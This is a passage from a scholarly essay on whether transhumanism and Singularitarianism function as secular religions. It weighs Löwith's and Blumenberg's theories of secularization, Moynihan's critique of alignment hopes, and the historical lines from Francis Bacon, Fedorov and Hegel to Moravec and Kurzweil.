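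The critic Wesley J. Smith (2012) drew the opposite conclusion from a similar result, a poll of readers of a transhumanist website in which 59.88 per cent were atheists and 10.78 per cent agnostics. He took it as support for his opinion that transhumanism is a religion, a "desperate attempt" to get the benefits of faith from a materialist world view. His theory does predict that unbelievers will be drawn to transhumanism, but so does the more ordinary explanation that a secular movement attracts secular people, and the poll cannot distinguish between them.

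Smith's theory also does not easily account for people who add transhumanism to an existing faith. The Mormon Transhumanist Association (2011) had 120 members at the end of 2010. Of these, 77 per cent belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and 77 per cent were theists. All members supported both the Transhumanist Declaration and the association's own Mormon Transhumanist Affirmation. Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, taught in 1844 that human beings can become gods, so Mormons can combine their faith with transhumanism more easily than most Christians can.

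Hughes quotes a 2006 document that draws parallels between religious prophecy and predictions about technology. In its account, the Millennium and the singularity are both approaching, though people scoff. Bodies will be transfigured "in the twinkling of an eye", and technology may enhance them. People may attain immortality or exchange their biological bodies for something more durable. Resurrection may be an ordinance that people perform for one another, and science may supply the means. This last parallel matters most because it gives believers a religious reason to do the engineering themselves.

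The Mormon Transhumanist Association shows that a person can hold both religious and transhumanist beliefs, but not that transhumanism is a religion. The association supports its members in their own faiths and does not consider itself a religious body. *The Compatibility of Religion and Transhumanism* (2012), its summary of a talk by Hughes, distinguishes a minimal commitment to transforming human beings, which any faith could adopt, from transhumanism as a particular Enlightenment ideology. Mormon transhumanists have adopted the minimal commitment and take their theology from their own church.

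### "Religious, if not a religion"

Hopkins thinks religion and transhumanism both begin in dissatisfaction with what he calls the "animal account", the view that people are only clever, mortal animals. Contented secular humanists accept this account. Other people regret it and learn to cope, or vaguely hope it is false. Religious believers and transhumanists both work to get beyond the animal condition. Hopkins recalls a minister who told an interviewer that he believed in God because "the alternative is too horrible to imagine". Hopkins thinks a secular transhumanist would understand this answer better than many secular humanists would.

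Religions have relied on faith, obedience and practices such as meditation, while transhumanists add technology. Hopkins also denies that transhumanism offers an ultimate purpose. Transhumanists argue for the freedom to surpass biological limits, but a posthuman who had surpassed them all could still "sit around bored, depressed, or awash in angst". He concludes that transhumanism is a cultural movement and "not best understood" as a religion.

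Tirosh-Samuelson supports her case by quoting Hopkins's remark that transhumanism could be seen as "religious, if not a religion". Hopkins meant, more narrowly, that some people may use technology to seek God, as others use prayer or singing, and that for them it becomes part of a religious life.

His argument about purpose works better for transhumanism in general than for Singularitarianism. Believing that the universe is becoming intelligent, and that we are the ones to start the process, gives a person a purpose.

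### The Singularitarians' list

Singularitarians usually reject the comparison with religion altogether. The list of differences that Hughes copied from Wikipedia in 2012 also includes rationalism, naturalism, belief based on evidence, and the absence of religious trappings and anthropomorphism. The list describes what Singularitarians are supposed to think, and their writings match it unevenly.

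The claim about natural causes holds. The pseudonymous blogger Singularity Utopia (2011), in *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, calls the singularity "the opposite of religion" because it rests on confidence in human powers rather than supernatural ones. Messerly (2018), in *Is Transhumanism A Religion?*, compares religious belief to saying that unicorns exist, and transhumanism to using biotechnology to make one. The second is "an engineering project", which can fail in ways anyone can observe. None of Chalmers's premises involves anything outside nature either. The movement is therefore not a religion if religion requires belief in the supernatural, but Geertz's definition has no such requirement, so it leaves the question open.

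Human agency is less straightforward. The list includes both the claim that humans cause the event and the claim that its nature depends on what they do. Yudkowsky's institute accepted both, since it existed to make the first superintelligence friendly. But Kurzweil insists that the trends he plots have continued unhindered through wars, plagues and depressions, and Hughes finds that most Singularitarians think bans and energy crises are unlikely to stop these trends. On this view, people do the work, but no particular group could prevent the outcome by deciding against it. Jordan, who belongs to the movement, objects that effort would be pointless if history guaranteed a better future. This objection applies to Kurzweil's forecast only if the event is guaranteed to turn out well, and not just to happen.

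The writers disagree about how uncertain the future is. Vinge and Good both named extinction as a possible result, and Hugo de Garis thinks a catastrophe with runaway robots is the more likely outcome. Reynolds (2008) reports in *Transhumanists as Nihilists* that almost a third of respondents to the 2007 survey predicted "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds takes "cataclysmic" to mean harmful, though a respondent who wanted upheaval might have chosen the same answer. Kurzweil is the exception, and has repeatedly predicted that AI will do everything a person can by 2029 and that the singularity will come in 2045.

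Unlike any prophet in 4 Ezra, Kurzweil offers data that others can check. In 2010 he put the accuracy of his own predictions at 86 per cent, but *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates have been much lower. Yudkowsky set a stricter standard when he told the science journalist Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that nobody arrives at a well-calibrated 99 per cent belief without strong evidence and good priors, meaning sensible starting probabilities. Accepting that standard distinguishes Singularitarians from believers who rely on revelation, though a forecast can fall short of it without making the forecaster religious.

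The remaining items are mixed. Religious trappings are few and often jokes, such as the picture in *The Singularity Is Near* of Kurzweil as a street prophet of the End Times. Unbelievers suffer no revenge, but Moravec warns that humans who "dally too long on slow Earth" may be eaten for their matter and energy. Hughes calls this damnation for late adopters, though it punishes them for being slow, whatever they believed. Some Singularitarians are also certain that future AIs will treat ordinary humans with great compassion, which is hard to reconcile with avoiding anthropomorphism.

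The list therefore succeeds against the charge of supernatural belief and does less well against the charge that Kurzweil's version has a fixed plot.

### Marxism, the climate movement and sport

Singularitarianism could still serve as a religion for its adherents despite these differences. The problem with defining religion by function is that other movements also qualify.

Marxism tells its followers where history is going, what is wrong with the present and what they should do about it. Hopkins notes that religious critics have long called it a false religion, and Tirosh-Samuelson finds much in common between Communism and Huxley's programme. Horváth and Lovász count environmentalism as a secular faith because its believers treat the environment as a supreme value that gives their lives meaning. Organized sport gives its supporters a community, a calendar, songs and a loyalty that often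 lasts for life. Hopkins complains that if passion and devotion were enough to make a religion, we could not tell "being a Christian" from "being a Red Sox fan". Geertz's definition excludes the baseball fan, since the Red Sox offer no general picture of the world, but includes the Marxist and the climate activist.

Calling a movement a religion is little evidence about whether its beliefs are true. A climate activist may find purpose, fellowship and a vision of catastrophe in the movement, but temperature measurements still establish that the planet is warming. Anyone can check those measurements without studying the activist's emotional needs. Likewise, we cannot tell whether machines will improve themselves from the fact that belief in the singularity gives someone purpose.

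The label "religion" can still be informative about the believers if it refers to the function the movement serves for them. Singularitarianism offers many of its followers a way to escape death, through uploading or through being frozen until medicine improves, which Marxism, environmentalism and baseball do not. It therefore competes with religions that promise eternal life. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge, himself a transhumanist, expects technological immortality to put religions "largely out of business". Tirosh-Samuelson reports that he has tried to document that people with traditional religious beliefs are more critical of enhancement, as one would expect of rivals. The Mormon transhumanists are a small exception to this rivalry.

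Most successionists do not offer an escape from death. Someone who expects AI to replace humanity, and does not expect to join it, may still get a purpose from the belief.

### Doubts about "secular religion"

Some scholars would rather give up the category of "secular religion". An essay in The New Atlantis calls the phrase almost as odd as "square circle". It responds to critics who call environmentalism a religion and think that this alone makes it deeply problematic. Adapting T. S. Eliot, the essay argues that environmentalism can stand in for religion because what we call our religion is itself a stand-in, and that something similar applies to transhumanism.

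Tirosh-Samuelson has since gone from calling transhumanism a faith to calling it idolatry, arguing that transhumanists venerate human products and put them in God's place. Sherbert (2025), in *Transhumanism, Religion, and Techno-Idolatry*, replies that transhumanists often use religious language as metaphor and treat their machines as aids to an unfinished future, not as gods. He calls part of her critique "theological gatekeeping". The charge is serious for a Jew or a Christian, for whom trusting a made thing as one should trust God is wrong even if the thing works, but it gives an atheist no reason to abandon transhumanism.

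In *Transhumanism*, Sherbert (2024) accepts that the concept of religion has historically favoured Christianity, but still describes transhumanism as a survival of Christian ideology. He follows the philosopher Jacques Derrida, who held, in a long-running debate about secularization, that a secularized concept remains religious. As Sherbert acknowledges, democracy, tolerance and reason also carry a religious inheritance on this view. This is a difficulty for his argument, because the inheritance then cannot be what makes transhumanism suspect.

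The religion scholar Suzanne van Geuns wants to keep the term but change its use. Her August 2026 essay in The Immanent Frame compares two uses of the idea. In 1904 Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", hoped that eugenics would become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". He was recommending that science take over religion's authority in government and in people's choice of partners. Torres, by contrast, calls belief in a coming age of intelligence a "secular religion" to accuse people who claim to follow reason alone of seeking the meaning that religion used to give them.

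Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have also traced the ideas behind AI development to eugenics and warned that they could lead to similar horrors. Van Geuns objects that eugenics was ordinary science in its day and that statistics developed along with it, so the connection is too widespread to work as "a simple taint".

For van Geuns, the term "secular religion" is "not a gotcha but a guidepost". Scholars can use it to find the moment when one age is supposed to hand over to the next. Galton expected religion to hand its authority to science. Sam Altman thanks our parents and grandparents for building the "scaffolding" of progress, and van Geuns points out that AI models must take in what those generations wrote and drew before they can supersede them. Companies then own the models and sell access by subscription, which she calls "a startlingly literal transfer of ownership".

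## What it means to call an idea secularized

In France in the late 1500s, the word "secularization" first meant transferring property from the Church to worldly owners (Torbidoni, 2020, *Secularization, a valid category?*). Scholars later applied it to ideas, and after the Second World War several German philosophers argued over whether ideas can be transferred from religion to secular thought as property can.

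*Contested modernity* (Griffioen, 2020), a study of that debate, uses the example of an empty village church to distinguish two senses of "secularized." In the first, religion disappears, and the church stands empty because people have stopped coming. In the second, something religious survives in a new use, as when the church becomes a bookshop. People who call the singularity a secularized eschatology mean the second sense, which is easy to use loosely. Griffioen quotes a journalist who wrote that if the forest is the god of our age, the houseplant is its Madonna. Anyone making a serious claim of this kind has to say what survived and how it got from the old setting to the new one.

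### Löwith on progress

Karl Löwith, a philosopher whom the Nazis had driven out of Germany, gave the best-known account of this kind in *Meaning in History* (1949).

1. Christians believe that history is heading for a final salvation. They have a reason to believe it, which is that God has promised it and will bring it about from outside history.
2. The Greeks had no such belief. They thought that events move in cycles, and they looked for truth in things that do not change. The expectation of a future fulfilment came into Western thought from Jewish prophecy and Christian eschatology.
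3. Modern believers in progress, from Voltaire to Marx, kept the shape of the Christian story. They too describe one history of all humanity, with one goal in the future, and they look forward to it with hope.
4. They removed God from the story. In Voltaire, as Löwith put it in a short congress paper, human will and reason replaced the will of God and divine providence.
5. Nothing in the record of events shows that history has a purpose.
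6. The modern belief in progress therefore lacks the grounds it needs. It has given up the promise and cannot find a substitute in the evidence.

Löwith called the result "Christian by derivation and anti-Christian by consequence". Many readers have taken him to mean that progress is a bad idea because it is Christian in origin, which Griffioen argues is a mistake. The first four steps are mostly history. They explain how people came to believe in progress, but Löwith's verdict that this belief is an error depends on the fifth step, on which he thought Christian faith and Greek reason agree. A Christian hopes for salvation beyond this world, while a Stoic accepts fate and hopes for nothing. Modern people want to hope like the Christian while believing, like the Stoic, in only this world. Löwith, who preferred the Stoics, thought nobody could consistently do both.

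According to Torbidoni, Löwith denied that humanity itself improves through history, because he thought human nature stays the same. He didn't deny that science and technology advance. He also didn't blame secularization entirely on enemies of the Church, but traced it back to Joachim of Fiore, a devout monk who hoped to make the world holier and expected an age of the Spirit within history, before its end.

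The jurist Carl Schmitt, who later defended the Nazi regime, argued in *Political Theology* (1922) that the main concepts of the modern theory of the state are secularized theological concepts. For example, the all-powerful God became the all-powerful lawgiver. Schmitt regretted this process because he thought it drained public life of meaning.

The political philosopher Eric Voegelin called modernity a Gnostic age in *The New Science of Politics* (1952). The Gnostics were ancient religious groups who thought a lesser god had made the world and hoped to escape it through special knowledge. Voegelin saw the same revulsion at the world in modern revolutionaries, who try to achieve within history the perfection that Christians await from God. Theologians still use his vocabulary. The essay *The artifice of eternity* says that transhumanism replaces the vision of God with "an immanentized eschatology",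 meaning one that has moved inside the world. Voegelin's label suits Moravec's impatience with the human body fairly well. It suits Kurzweil less well, because he wants to make all matter intelligent, whereas the Gnostics wanted to leave it behind.

### Blumenberg's reply

By 1962 scholars generally accepted that progress, reason, science and individual freedom were secular versions of medieval Christian concepts, according to *Hans Blumenberg, Arbeit am Mythos*, a review of one of Blumenberg's later books. Blumenberg, then a young philosopher, attacked this consensus that year at a German congress on progress, with Löwith present. He expanded the attack in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age*, published in German in 1966 and in English in 1983.

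Blumenberg took the comparison with property literally. If someone seizes a monastery, a court can ask which building it was, whether the monks owned it, and whether the new owner took it against their will. He tested Löwith's claim about progress with the same three questions.

- **What content passed from one side to the other?** In Christian eschatology the end breaks into history from outside. A believer in progress looks at something already happening and extends it into the future. Blumenberg could find no single content in both.
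- **Did Christianity own it?** The first Christians expected the end at any moment, and that expectation faded when the end did not come. In the Middle Ages people feared the end more than they hoped for it, so it is an unlikely source of modern optimism.
- **Did the secular world take it?** Blumenberg thought that Christians had turned towards worldly history by themselves, once they had to live with the delay. One of his chapter titles speaks of secularization "by eschatology" instead of the secularization of eschatology.

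Blumenberg traced the idea of progress to many limited advances. Astronomers with telescopes saw planets that nobody had seen before, and it began to seem that the mere passing of time helped people to learn. Seventeenth-century writers argued over whether modern literature could equal that of the ancients. From advances like these, people drew the modest conclusion that those who come later can build on what others have done, which does not require a final goal. Fernández (2021), in *Blumenberg, Worldmaking, and Belatedness*, stresses how much Blumenberg took from Immanuel Kant's picture of an "unfinished world", in which there is always more for people to do.

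Blumenberg still had to explain Hegel, Marx and Comte, who plainly did think that history had a direction. He explains them through "reoccupation", in which a new idea takes over the position an old one held. Christians could say what the whole of history was for, because they believed it began with the Creation and would end with the Last Judgement. When that answer lost its authority, people kept asking the question, and nineteenth-century philosophers answered it with progress, the best idea available to them. The idea had worked well for describing improvements in things like telescopes, but now it had to explain all of history, which Blumenberg says "overextends" it.

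On this theory, Christians had once done the same thing. Greek philosophers had offered grand theories of the cosmos, and religious thinkers felt they had to match them. The Jewish philosopher Philo of Alexandria and the early Church Fathers could get such a theory out of Genesis only by reading much of it as allegory. If Blumenberg is right, it is hard to call Christianity the original owner of the big questions.

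The weak point in Blumenberg's theory is how to tell a leftover question from a real one, an objection Griffioen attributes to the historian Laurence Dickey. Blumenberg considers the wish to know history's purpose a Christian leftover, and the wish to make life safer a legitimate human need. He cannot draw that distinction from history alone, since both wishes have a history. He needs a theory of what human beings need, which he worked out only in later books. If people everywhere tend to ask where things are heading, then someone who answers "towards superintelligence" may be giving a poor answer, but is not answering a question left over from Christianity.

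### Causes and forms

Löwith replied in a 1968 review, translated by Torbidoni, that he had never been talking about property. He wrote that all births in history are illegitimate, and that we can be no surer of where a complicated historical development came from than of who a child's father is. His claim was that prophecy and eschatology had created a "horizon" of future fulfilment, within which the modern idea of history became possible. He did not think it counted against him that the Christian end lies outside history and the modern one inside, because moving the end inside history was exactly what he meant by secularizing it.

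Griffioen agrees that Blumenberg attacked a position Löwith did not hold. Löwith mostly wrote about a pattern that stays while its contents change, and his statement that progress "had to assume the function of providence" is very close to Blumenberg's idea of reoccupation.

Torbidoni goes further and argues that Blumenberg and Löwith were working at different levels. Blumenberg asked what caused people to believe in progress, while Löwith asked what a philosophy of history aims at, and so what form the idea has. Both could be right, because astronomers may have caused the belief in progress, and the belief may still have the form of a salvation story when applied to the whole of history.

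This settles much of the dispute, but Löwith's argument cannot rest on form alone. That Christianity made the modern idea possible is a claim about causes, and Torbidoni himself describes the link Löwith saw as causal. If Löwith's defenders gave up that claim, they would have only a resemblance, like the one Geraci found, and no case that the modern idea descended from Christianity.

### The singularity on each model

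In Löwith's model, the singularity is an eschaton, a final event that gives history its meaning, but without the grounds Christians had for believing in theirs. Kurzweil presents the history of the universe as a single story with a happy ending, but his law of accelerating returns is about speed and, unlike a divine promise, gives no reason to expect the ending to be happy. Löwith had already dismissed this way of thinking in the 1960s, when he called talk of "man until now" and "man of the future" the most trivial sign of the modern obsession with history.

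He was equally critical of pessimists. He regarded theories of inevitable decline as inverted theories of progress, because they also claim to know where history is going. This criticism applies to anyone who thinks that extinction by AI is humanity's destiny, but not to an engineer who describes a particular way a machine could go wrong, or to I. J. Good, whose argument about an intelligence explosion includes no claim about what history is for.

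On Blumenberg's model, Good's argument starts as a limited claim about machines, which people can test against evidence, as Thorstad did. The claim is stretched when someone uses it to answer a different question. Moravec moves from predicting that robots will outdo us to concluding that we should "bow out". Someone could go further and say that producing such machines was the purpose of human history, but no fact about chip design supports that. On this model, a reader can accept the forecast and reject the purpose without deciding whether either is Christian.

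Blumenberg's three questions are also useful against loose claims of borrowing. Sherbert's description of Christian ideology in a "secular-scientific guise" implies that the same content has survived in a new form. That content is hard to identify. If it is eternal life, Paul expected risen bodies, whereas Kurzweil expects software. Christian ownership is also doubtful, because Buddhists too looked forward to very long lives in a just kingdom. Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Artificial Religion*, traces our ideas about AI both to Western religious culture and to aspirations he considers universal. Nor was the removal clearly one-sided, since some of the people who joined Christian hopes to evolution and technology were Christians. The more modest claim that transhumanists are answering questions Christians taught Europeans to ask does not have to pass these tests.

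### Moynihan on whether history will end

Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, has applied Blumenberg directly to AI. He wrote *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* in early 2024, after a crisis at OpenAI had led commentators to call the split between advocates of faster AI and advocates of safer AI a "religious schism". He finds Christian precedents for both sides.

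Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest, was a predecessor of the accelerationists. He believed that all of cosmic history is a rise towards greater intelligence, and wrote that its completion would require "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". This is a religious precedent for the idea that people should make way for something better, which Geraci's elements of apocalypticism did not include. Moynihan traces the idea to ancient writers for whom perfection meant the end of everything that makes us separate and limited beings. He suggests that it may have begun with an accident of language, since the Greek words for "perfect", "end" and "die" are related. The suggestion is ingenious, but related Greek words are weak evidence about why people in California hold such a view today.

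On the safety side, Moynihan points to medieval theologians such as William of Ockham, who distinguished what God has chosen to do from the far wider range of things God could do. A God considered only as unlimited power, with no tie to goodness as we understand it, is frightening. Moynihan compares this fear to the fear of a superintelligence that is not "aligned", meaning that its aims do not fit human interests.

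Moynihan presents Löwith as accusing modernity of theft, a reading Griffioen rejects, but little in Moynihan's argument depends on it. He takes from Blumenberg the idea that religions create expectations that outlast them. His example is Bertrand Russell, a firm atheist who was still distressed that the universe will one day run down, which he thought would make all human effort pointless. Moynihan observes that people feel cheated of an inheritance only if part of them thinks they were owed it.

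Moynihan thinks the overstretched idea in AI is alignment. In its limited form, alignment is the sensible project of building powerful machines that do not harm us. But some people also hope that an aligned superintelligence will find the final and best answer to how everyone should live, which we should then fix permanently and spread through the universe. To Moynihan, this hope resembles the Christian millennium. He admits to some overstretching of his own at the end of his 2020 book on the history of the idea of human extinction, which he distinguishes sharply from religious apocalypse. He also insists that none of this makes the dangers of AI less real.

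His reasons for rejecting a final state would be just as good if nobody had ever believed in a Christian millennium. He argues that history will continue as long as reasoning beings exist, because they correct their mistakes, and that a value nobody could ever revise would not be worth much. He adds Isaiah Berlin's point that some great goods conflict, so no arrangement could contain them all. The genealogy explains why the final state tempts people, and it may also be a reason to check their arguments for it more carefully.

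The criticism works less well against successionists. Moynihan says that history will continue while there are rational agents "of whatever sort", and a successionist can agree and add that AIs will carry it on after us. Moynihan's criticism applies to people who expect machines to finish history. He offers little against those who only want to hand it over to machines, beyond his closing remark that he likes humans.

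Blumenberg thought that the modern age began when theologians like Ockham described God's will as so free that people could no longer assume the world existed for their benefit. People responded by setting out to understand and improve the world themselves, which Blumenberg calls self-assertion. He defended progress as part of that effort. Submitting to an AI whose will we cannot understand would mean giving up the effort, so it would be strange to call it the next stage of progress in his sense. A successionist therefore cannot simply take over Blumenberg's defence of the modern age, though this does not prove that a handover would be wrong.

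### Baggot, Cannon and the Christian inheritance

Some theologians still make the charge of borrowing in a form close to the one Blumenberg attacked. Michael Baggot, a Catholic priest who teaches bioethics in Rome, argues in *The Daring and Disappointing Dreams of Transhumanism's Secular Eschatology* (2024) that transhumanism, a largely secular movement, "borrows heavily from both Christian orthodoxy and heresies". He traces its forerunners from the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon, who looked for an elixir of life, to Teilhard, and says that Julian Huxley then stripped away the religious trappings.

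Löwith wanted people to give up the hope that history will save them, whereas Baggot wants transhumanists to keep their hope and direct it back to God. He recommends the doctrine of theosis, which teaches that human beings can come to share in God's life through grace. He calls this "authentic divinization" and places it in the Catholic "patrimony". These terms imply ownership, and Blumenberg would have asked for proof of it. If transhumanists also borrowed from heretics, the Catholic Church was not their only source.

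But Baggot's explanation of the movement's appeal is nearer to Blumenberg than to Löwith. At a 2025 panel, according to Catholic Review, he said that many people now see religion as a set of "dreams that have not been fulfilled" and turn to transhumanism because it claims to make actual progress. On this account, a new answer replaces an old one that has failed. His main objection to mind uploading is that people are essentially bodily, so a digital copy would be a replica of a dead person. Whether he is right doesn't depend on whether transhumanists borrowed the idea of uploading from Christianity.

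Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, replied to Baggot the same year in *Beyond Disappointing Dreams of Sectarian Eschatology* (Cannon 2024). His main complaint is that Baggot criticizes part of transhumanism as if it were the whole. Baggot discusses religious forerunners such as Teilhard but almost ignores today's Mormon and other Christian transhumanists. The complaint is partly fair, though Baggot does call the movement "largely" secular, which fits the 2007 survey of its members. But Löwith's fourth step is false for transhumanists who believe in God. They never removed God from the story, so their hope, whatever its faults, has not lost its warrant.

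Cannon concedes that many secular transhumanists have a "misrecognized religiosity" and that some despise the body. He calls theosis the most powerful doctrine in Christianity, but he and Baggot disagree about what it involves. Cannon rejects an immaterial soul and a supernatural heaven as escapist, thinks that uploading is compatible with reverence for the body, and treats life-extending technology as faith put into action. He also declines to dismiss Pelagianism, the ancient teaching that people can become good by their own efforts, as mere heresy. The two men therefore differ over how much of the work of salvation God leaves to human beings, and a history of who borrowed from whom could not settle that. Cannon also disagrees with secular transhumanists, arguing that transhumanism without God is incoherent.

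## The historical evidence that these hopes descend from religion

Hopes about AI could have come to resemble Christian ones in three ways. Futurists may have borrowed from Christianity, directly or through earlier writers. People everywhere may share a wish to escape death and injustice, and look to both religion and technology to satisfy it. Or people may have reached similar conclusions independently, by reasoning about machines and brains.

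If the futurists borrowed their hopes from religion, there should be evidence of who read whom, and they should have kept details that their own arguments don't need, just as pupils who copy repeat each other's mistakes. If a common wish is responsible, the same hopes should appear in cultures that had no contact with Christianity. If independent reasoning is responsible, the arguments should work without a religious premise, and people with very different upbringings should arrive at them.

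### From Francis Bacon to Ray Kurzweil

Hughes starts his history in 1626 with Francis Bacon's novel *New Atlantis*. The links in this history vary in strength. In some cases, there is evidence that one writer used another's work. In others, the two writers shared a milieu or only had similar ideas.

Bacon's *New Atlantis* describes an island whose scientists aim at "effecting all things possible", including longer life, some return of youth and the making of new species. Christianity's influence on Bacon is documented in his description of science as a way to regain the dominion over nature that Adam lost at the Fall. Bacon's influence on the Marquis de Condorcet is also documented, since Condorcet wrote a commentary on the novel. In the 1790s Condorcet and the English philosopher William Godwin both proposed that reason would eventually conquer disease and death as well as oppression. It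 is harder to show that either man took this idea from Christian eschatology. Godwin had been a Protestant minister before he lost his faith, and Condorcet was a fierce critic of the Church, so it is safest to classify the connection as a shared milieu.

Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian Orthodox librarian of the late nineteenth century, held the most openly religious version of these hopes. He taught that humanity's common task was to raise all its dead ancestors through science and to settle other planets to make room for them. This is far closer to the Christian resurrection than anything in Condorcet. But Hughes, who cites a 2010 study of Fedorov, says that historians have only begun to recover this strand of thought. Since Western historians were still rediscovering Fedorov, Moravec and Kurzweil are unlikely to have inherited much from him, though their hopes resemble his.

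In Britain the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane predicted in 1923 that people would one day choose their own genetic traits. In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal, who belonged to the same circle of left-wing scientists, went further and imagined people colonizing space in cyborg bodies with their brains linked to machines. "After all it is the brain that counts", he wrote, in a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times review *Of God and the Machine*. Bernal took his title, *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, from the traditional Christian list of the soul's enemies, though this shows only that he borrowed a phrase.

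Moravec first published on mind uploading in 1978, in the science-fiction magazine *Analog*, about fifty years after Bernal. Science fiction had been full of such ideas for decades, so a shared milieu connects the two men. Moravec's influence on Kurzweil is documented in Kurzweil's own books, which discuss Moravec's work.

The evidence of religious influence is strongest for Bacon, the earliest figure, and weakest for the thinkers just before Moravec. Even an unbroken line of influence would not prove that these hopes descend from religion, because a reader can take one idea from a book and leave another. Condorcet could have learned from Bacon that scientists should work together without believing that they were repairing the damage done by Adam.

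### Noble's religion of technology

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western technology as a whole has always been a religious project. The blog post *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, on The Frailest Thing, quotes him insisting that he meant this "literally and historically."

The historian Keith Thomas summarized and criticized Noble's argument in The New York Review of Books in 1998. Noble begins with John Scotus Erigena, a ninth-century philosopher who taught that the mechanical arts could help people recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost. In the thirteenth century, Roger Bacon joined this idea to Joachim of Fiore's expectation of a new age. He thought that useful inventions would also help Christians withstand the Antichrist. Francis Bacon and his followers made the restoration of Adam's powers a goal of organized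 science, and Noble thinks that the Freemasons later passed this goal on to engineers. He finds the same goal in the twentieth century among builders of nuclear weapons, spacecraft and AI. He complains that technologists absorbed in dreams of salvation neglect what people need.

Thomas accepts that religion and science were closely connected in Francis Bacon's time, but he draws a distinction that Noble overlooks. Some Protestants expected the saints to rule on earth for a thousand years before the end, which gave them a reason to improve the world in preparation. Many more simply thought that the Last Judgement was near, and that belief gave them no reason to invent anything.

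Thomas finds the modern evidence much weaker. Noble conceded that most of the researchers he described as stuck in Christian mythology were agnostics or atheists. Noble also took metaphors for beliefs. When the physicist Robert Oppenheimer called the first nuclear test "Trinity", Noble traced the name to a poem by John Donne and then to the hope of restoring Adam's perfection. Thomas replies that NASA's use of the names Mercury, Saturn and Apollo would equally prove the influence of the Roman gods. A letter to The New York Review of Books about Thomas's review pointed out that Oppenheimer had also alluded to Hindu scripture, which Noble's method could treat as evidence that the bomb was a Hindu project.

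Religion may have only excused the inventions rather than caused them. The religion scholar Michael Barnes, in a review for Metanexus, argues that people in religious times had to justify new machines on religious grounds, whatever their real motives. The horse collar, improved glass-making and the spread of windmills all came before Joachim. In his earlier books, Noble himself explained modern technology by the interests of corporations and the United States Air Force. Barnes is persuasive about windmills, but his theory also predicts that religious justifications will disappear as readers become less religious. Moravec's use of biblical language for a largely secular audience fits that prediction poorly.

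Gerrie (2005), in *Techno-Eschatology*, admires Noble's research but asks how the hopes of a few intellectuals became the unconscious faith of millions, and why that faith survived when churchgoing declined. Noble also says little about Christians who distrusted human ambition, such as Augustine, Calvin and the Mennonites, and this omission makes the Christian tradition look more enthusiastic about such ambition than it was.

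The Los Angeles Times reviewer was more impressed, because Noble's theory might help explain why Europe, which was behind China in technology around the year 1000, later overtook it. But Europe also differed from China in many other ways. Thomas makes a closer comparison within Europe and doubts that Bacon's millennialist followers achieved more than French and Dutch scientists who did not share their beliefs.

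### Boole, Turing and Wiener

Labowe-Stoll argues in *The Deep Spiritual History of AI* that AI in particular has a "provable historical genealogy" in religion, a narrower claim than Noble's. The best evidence is George Boole, the nineteenth-century mathematician whose algebra underlies digital computers. Boole had what he called a mystical experience at seventeen, and he believed that his mathematics would reveal the mind of God. This documents a religious motive for the algebra, but programmers now use it without that motive, just as chemists use equipment that alchemists invented.

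The evidence about Alan Turing is much weaker. In a 1950 paper, he suggested that people who built thinking machines would be "providing mansions for the souls" that God creates. He was replying in theological terms to the objection that only humans have souls, and he had first written of that objection, "I am unable to accept any part of this." Labowe-Stoll nevertheless treats the paper as close to a theological meditation.

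Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, thought about machines in religious terms, comparing them to the golem, the clay man of Jewish legend whom a sacred text brings to life. But he used the legend to warn about people who would turn automation to profit or nuclear war. If he inherited something from religion, it was a story about the dangers of making such beings, whereas Moravec was confident in them.

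### Zimmerman on Hegel and Kurzweil

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argues in *The Singularity: A Crucial Phase in Divine Self-Actualization?* (2008) that Kurzweil repeats a secularized form of Christianity found in the work of the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel.

The history starts with theosis, the sharing in God's life that Baggot recommends to transhumanists. Martin Luther wrote in 1515 that God becomes man so that man should become God, and thought this could happen only through God's grace. Hegel, who trained in theology at a Lutheran seminary, turned the doctrine into a theory of history. In his theory, God, or Spirit, is incomplete at first and becomes fully conscious only as humans come to understand the world and themselves. He borrowed a description of nature as "petrified intelligence", which human knowledge brings to life. Kurzweil, who also expects matter to become intelligent,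 says that a universe awakened in this way is about as close to God as he can imagine.

Hegel and Kurzweil both put God at the end of history instead of the beginning. Hegel thought human beings could complete the process, while Kurzweil thinks it needs posthumans. Hegel also wrote that great historical figures must trample many an innocent flower, and Zimmerman asks whether people who felt they were serving the universe might treat humanity the same way.

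Luther's influence on Hegel is documented, but the case for Hegel's influence on Kurzweil rests only on a close resemblance between their ideas. Zimmerman says that futurists like Kurzweil draw on the tradition "wittingly or unwittingly" but does not show that Kurzweil learned it from Hegel. Hegel is also not the only possible source. *Appendix L*, an essay on Kurzweil, compares him with Teilhard de Chardin as well as Hegel.

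In *Religious Motifs in Technological Posthumanism*, Zimmerman (2009) finds more possible sources for Kurzweil's movement, including the Gnostics' contempt for the body, the mystics' absorption into God and Joachim's three ages of history. Another is the Hermeticists, Renaissance followers of supposedly ancient Egyptian texts, who thought that people could gain the knowledge to perfect nature. He came to doubt that Gnosticism, or any single concept, could explain so much. In *Last Man or Overman*, Zimmerman (2011) describes Kurzweil's view as a variety of Hermetic humanism and argues that both Löwith's and Blumenberg's accounts of progress neglected this esoteric tradition. Because Kurzweil's ideas resemble those of so many predecessors, we cannot establish from resemblance alone which ones he inherited.

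### What a common wish and independent reasoning explain

Some of these hopes are older than Christianity. In the Mesopotamian *Epic of Gilgamesh*, a king searches for immortality, fails, and returns home having realized that building a city is a greater work. The Buddhist prophecy that Hughes cites combines long life with a better society, as Christians also did, and both texts are good evidence that different traditions shared a common wish.

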